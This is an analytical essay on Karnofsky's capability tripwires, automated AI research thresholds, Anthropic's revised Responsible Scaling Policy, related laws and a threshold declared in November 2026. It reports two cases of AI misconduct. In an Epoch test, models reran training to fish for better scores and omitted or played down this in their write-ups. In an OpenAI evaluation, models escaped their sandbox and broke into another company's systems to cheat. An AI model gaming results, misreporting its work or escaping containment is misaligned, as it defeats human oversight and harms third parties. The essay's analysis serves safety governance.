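The last tripwire, for AI research, is met if a model can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, for about the same total cost as the human researchers' salaries, benefits and computing. It is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, by any mechanism, compared with 2022–2024.

The concern is that AI capable of doing AI research could create a feedback loop. In 2024 the leading research teams probably had no more than a few hundred people each. A company with a model that could replace them could run many copies, which might be like adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. The copies would build better AI, which would be even better at research. Methods of building AI could then change quickly, with a growing risk that models develop dangerous goals. A company or country a few months ahead could end up with far more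 capable systems than anyone else, which would reward hurrying and neglecting safety.

The AI research tripwire calls for the widest preparation because faster AI progress leaves less time to see which danger comes next. A model that automates AI research might soon reach the weapons, cyber and persuasion tripwires as well, and might adapt quickly to research in fields such as robotics. Karnofsky wants security that can keep out the strongest espionage services, since a thief who started far behind could use the stolen model to catch up or even take the lead. Ideally, the developer's plan against power-seeking models would also have wide support among alignment researchers. Regulation and international coordination may be necessary too, because a race for scarce chip-making equipment could lead to violent conflict.

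In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a simpler rule, a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval, and proposes four minimum safeguards.

To test for the capability, Karnofsky suggests that evaluators give models tasks from the daily work of AI researchers, though some of the most important tasks may need months and a large computing budget. He also suggests that developers track how fast their models improve overall and look for signs of acceleration.

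The research group Epoch AI took the first approach in October 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of specialised chip time to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that technique or had internet access.

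Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous count, and 15 percent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 said it ran its repeats "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not match its results.

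This is good evidence that the models could not do "all" of a research team's work. The misleading write-ups also add to the cost of using them, because somebody has to check every result. However, the test used a single problem and compared the models with a successful piece of human research, which many projects by good researchers would also fail to match.

The evidence on acceleration, by contrast, suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building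 AI* that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the change came from AI.

Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling is dramatic if AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has already crossed this line. Anthropic told prospective investors in late 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.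 Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

A numerical threshold also needs a method of measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic for defining dramatic acceleration quite precisely without saying how it would measure it. The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline period. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, which overlaps with the end of Karnofsky's. If progress was already faster in that period than in 2022 and 2023, the acceleration over Karnofsky's baseline would be greater than METR's figure.

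A company can therefore meet the second condition while its models are still far from meeting the first. Cotra estimates how much help the researchers would be getting. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, the pace at which methods improve rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it would take nine times the labour. Cotra's estimate is four to nine times the labour at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times by now, because ideas get harder to find.

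The same square root weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. If computing power for experiments did not grow, a thousandfold increase in research labour, roughly what Karnofsky imagines, would make methods improve about 32 times as fast, and the speedup would shrink as the easy ideas ran out. Even so, companies have not prepared for anything close to that pace.

Tracking progress can reveal an acceleration only after it has started, which is a serious drawback in a test. Tests on individual models could give earlier warning, but METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

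### Candidates he left out

Karnofsky mentions several other abilities that might need tripwires. A model could help a terrorist with overall strategy instead of laboratory work, and specialised biological design tools might need their own thresholds. Automated research in robotics or surveillance could be dangerous, though he expects automated AI research to give earlier warning. He also considers help with avoiding detection during a cyberattack, and manipulation outside politics, where few people had linked a testing plan to a particular risk.

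His last candidate is a group of general abilities that includes planning, coordination and evading oversight. Models with these abilities could work together on large operations whose effects are hard to predict. He thinks tests of long research projects would partly cover these abilities.

An incident in July 2026 makes this omission look more important. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts OpenAI's disclosure that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information there that helped them cheat. Both of Karnofsky's cyber tripwires mainly concern what people could do with a model. Safeguards against jailbreaks and theft would not have stopped these models, which were acting without a malicious user.

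## How companies and governments took up the idea, and why Karnofsky revised it

Karnofsky offered his six tripwires as a sketch for others to correct. The most direct refinement came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. In 2025 it proposed that developers also track "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model would need before it could have a tripwire capability. For a cyberattack, these might include finding a flaw in a network and staying hidden once inside. Tracking them would give a developer several warnings before a model reached the tripwire. This is useful because Karnofsky describes the hardest test in detail and leaves the easier ones mostly to evaluators. But the proposal works only if the smaller abilities appear clearly before the dangerous one, a weakness that Barnett and Thiergart also saw in buffers.

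No government appears to have responded publicly to the paper. Capability thresholds in general have spread much further, but they were already spreading before the paper came out in December 2024, and Karnofsky had talked to company teams while drawing up his list. So a threshold that resembles one of his is weak evidence that anyone copied it.

### Company thresholds since the paper

Anthropic's policy has the closest resemblance to Karnofsky's tripwires. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, records that in March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company also split its AI research threshold in two, with "dramatic acceleration" as the higher level. Both phrases are close to Karnofsky's, but he had been advising Anthropic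 on this policy since about the autumn of 2024, so either could have taken the wording from the other.

Anthropic's current policy no longer mentions states in its higher weapons threshold. That threshold covers any well-resourced team that could use a model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists. Like Karnofsky, Anthropic compares this with what such a team could do in 2023. The lower threshold covers help for people with a basic technical education, but it omits Karnofsky's figures for money, time and chance of success.

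The AI research threshold can be met in the same two ways as Karnofsky's tripwire. Anthropic's models would meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. For example, if computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

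Even with these numbers, the threshold has been hard to define precisely. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it added that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they merely kept progress from slowing. Karnofsky wanted a tripwire definite enough to guide the design of a test, but Anthropic has had to keep revising this one as the company came closer to it.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack or persuasion. It does have one for a company relying heavily on AI systems that could sabotage its work, a danger Karnofsky mostly left out.

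Other developers disagree about persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped it from the categories in its Preparedness Framework and chose to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Karnofsky had found the damage from persuasion hard to quantify, and the companies' opposite decisions suggest that the question was still unsettled.

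### What the law requires

In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) counts early regulation among the successes of such frameworks. It says California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice have started to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its policy as influential, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

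California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose those thresholds. This is a much weaker duty than having to respect a particular tripwire. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These numbers measure harm, as Karnofsky's $10 billion and $100 billion figures do, but they don't specify which AI capabilities would make that harm likely.

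The European code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is somewhat more specific. It names four risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Signatories must also define levels of risk in terms of what their models can do. They set these levels themselves, but the regulator judges whether they have done so adequately.

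This is close to the kind of law Karnofsky recommended in 2024, and it came faster than he expected. But he had also hoped for rules stricter than the limits companies set for themselves. By February 2026 he thought no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious mitigations or a pause under defined conditions, which left it to companies to stop themselves when they reached a tripwire.

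### Karnofsky's case against the old policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that no longer implies the company will pause alone whenever its safeguards fall short. Karnofsky led the drafting. He had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, two months after publishing the tripwire paper. He attributes the change mainly to design flaws he saw once he was working with the policy every day, and not to a sudden rise in danger or a recent loss of hope in regulation.

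Anthropic's old policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined that level in detail but left the higher ones mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after supporting the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone, and Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity". Models passed most of the quick tests, while the slower studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.

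Karnofsky once imagined a single line that companies would cross while there was still time to prevent serious harm, but only once the evidence could persuade governments. He now thinks there may be a very long gap between those two points. A company that paused during the gap would look alarmist, he argues, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company leading the race can propose a draw more credibly than one that has already fallen behind.

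The grey zone is a stronger objection to one developer pausing alone than to tripwires. The tripwire paper already calls for precautions in uncertain cases, and Anthropic took them in May 2025 with a manageable burden. But the grey zone undermines the hope that crossing a tripwire would also convince everyone else. METR's version of the escape clause depended on that hope, because it required a developer that kept going to admit to its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now expects that few people would react to such an admission, and that other companies would learn they could drop their commitments when these became inconvenient.

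He also worried about the effect on Anthropic's judgement. If the company had decided a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required safeguards it did not have, so it would have had to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not capable enough or that the safeguards were on track. He does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but the decisions were becoming harder to check. Two weeks before the new policy came out, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

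His remaining objection is to goals that nobody can reach. The higher levels implied protecting model weights against states, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need such protection within two years. RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get there in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff could either take on projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was far away. He blames the way the goals were set, which was to work out what would make the risk low without asking whether a company could do it. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals drive work best.

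### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky's main evidence for setting achievable goals is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks. The company built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content about weapons, and he believes it would not have reached the same level of protection without the policy. Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to run them cheaply on every relevant product, other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies that offered its models to apply the same rules. A published requirement gave busy teams a common reason to cooperate. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

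Anthropic's policy has had mixed effects on security. It led the company to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a large file of model weights unnoticed. Karnofsky thinks this focus may have drawn effort away from duller measures that protect against many kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against theft by the company's own technical experts, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. In May 2025, the month the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers.

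The jailbreak example supports Karnofsky's claim that policies can change what companies do, though he is unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort. It lends less support to choosing goals by whether they look achievable, because Anthropic had derived this goal from the risk too, and in 2024 nobody knew when models would reliably refuse dangerous requests. A company that promised only what it expected to achieve might never have made this commitment.

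### What replaced the commitments

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace rare weapons experts, for example, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. It recommends considerably stricter protections for the industry, including security that would probably have to withstand well-resourced attackers. The company uses its industry recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

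Anthropic puts its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence beforehand, so the goal was probably not a token one, though the company both set it and judged the result.

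Every three to six months, the company also publishes a risk report on how capable its models are, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. If it decides to go ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly because competitors would create the risk anyway, it must explain that reasoning and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve. Outside experts must review any report that covers models past the AI research threshold and whose public version omits important information.

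Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, meaning one past the AI research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. These commitments apply when Anthropic is comfortably ahead or its rivals are careful. In a close race with careless rivals, the case that worried people in 2023, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic.

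### Whether the old policy was a promise

Critics reply that a commitment isn't real if a company can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome. Some say that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had relied on it, for example in deciding where to work. Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth in this and that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression, but he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He had always expected a first attempt at such a policy to change a lot.

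Part of the dispute concerns Karnofsky's 2024 paper on if-then commitments. Critics quote its statement that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" until the mitigations are ready. Karnofsky points to the paper's escape clause and its argument that voluntary commitments should lead to regulation. His reply is more convincing, because the paper as a whole makes clear that he did not expect careful companies to hold back indefinitely while others went ahead.

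The critics have a stronger case against Anthropic's policy. According to GovAI, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic states even more plainly in its current policy that, under the earlier one, it had promised to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company had reserved the right to revise the policy, and had mentioned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But a right to revise is a poor substitute for a clearly stated condition, because readers cannot tell which promises the company regards as provisional.

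The pressure Karnofsky describes was intentional, because the threat of a pause was supposed to make a company prepare. If it distorts the company's judgement, an alternative to removing the threat is to let someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The new policy moves partway towards this with outside reviews, but the reviewers cannot order a delay. Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, which is another reason to want someone outside the company to decide, though it does not make his argument wrong.

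Other critics object that Karnofsky treats political will as something AI companies cannot influence. They argue that a leading developer can influence it, and that Anthropic should have announced loudly that competition was forcing it to abandon a safety measure and that governments needed to step in. Karnofsky agrees that the matter cannot be left to companies, and thinks the revision makes that clear to regulators. But he made this point in the middle of a long defence of the new policy, not in the kind of prominent announcement these critics wanted.

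In *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, Michael Dickens (2025) asks what commitments people would have written several years earlier, and argues that AI has already crossed many of the lines they would have drawn. He concludes that companies should act as though they had made those commitments and pause while researchers work out the safeguards. The argument has some merit, because standards do drift. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a prompt for further tests.

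But Anthropic's stated reason was that the level it had first chosen for this ability did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. Early tripwires can be badly chosen, and Dickens's method cannot distinguish a sensible correction from a convenient one. It also lets people choose the old tripwires after seeing which ones AI has crossed. Karnofsky's requirement that each tripwire come with a threat model is a better guide, because outsiders can then ask whether the threat has changed or only the company's willingness to pay for safeguards.

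### A threshold met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI research threshold under its new policy. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration.

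Zinner reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's private August report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR also found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Karnofsky had predicted that it would be easier to be honest about risk once an honest answer had less serious consequences, and Anthropic did declare a crossing that it could have kept disputing. But the declaration appeared in a document for investors, where a misleading statement can bring legal liability, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the candour came from the new policy.

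This crossing would have required safeguards under the old policy that Karnofsky thought the company could not build in time. Anthropic, now following the new policy, said it was "evaluating the implications". On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted to secure model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

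Karnofsky had doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's promise to delay when clearly ahead probably didn't apply either, because the developers are so close. Anthropic seems to have slowed down by choice, for much the same reasons that would have applied under an if-then commitment.

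The delay shows that a company can slow down alone without immediate disaster for its business, but it is far shorter than the years of delay Karnofsky feared the old policy might require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. Anthropic will extend its delay if it thinks that necessary. Under an if-then commitment, outsiders would have known what had to be in place before training could start, but here they have to rely on the company's judgement.
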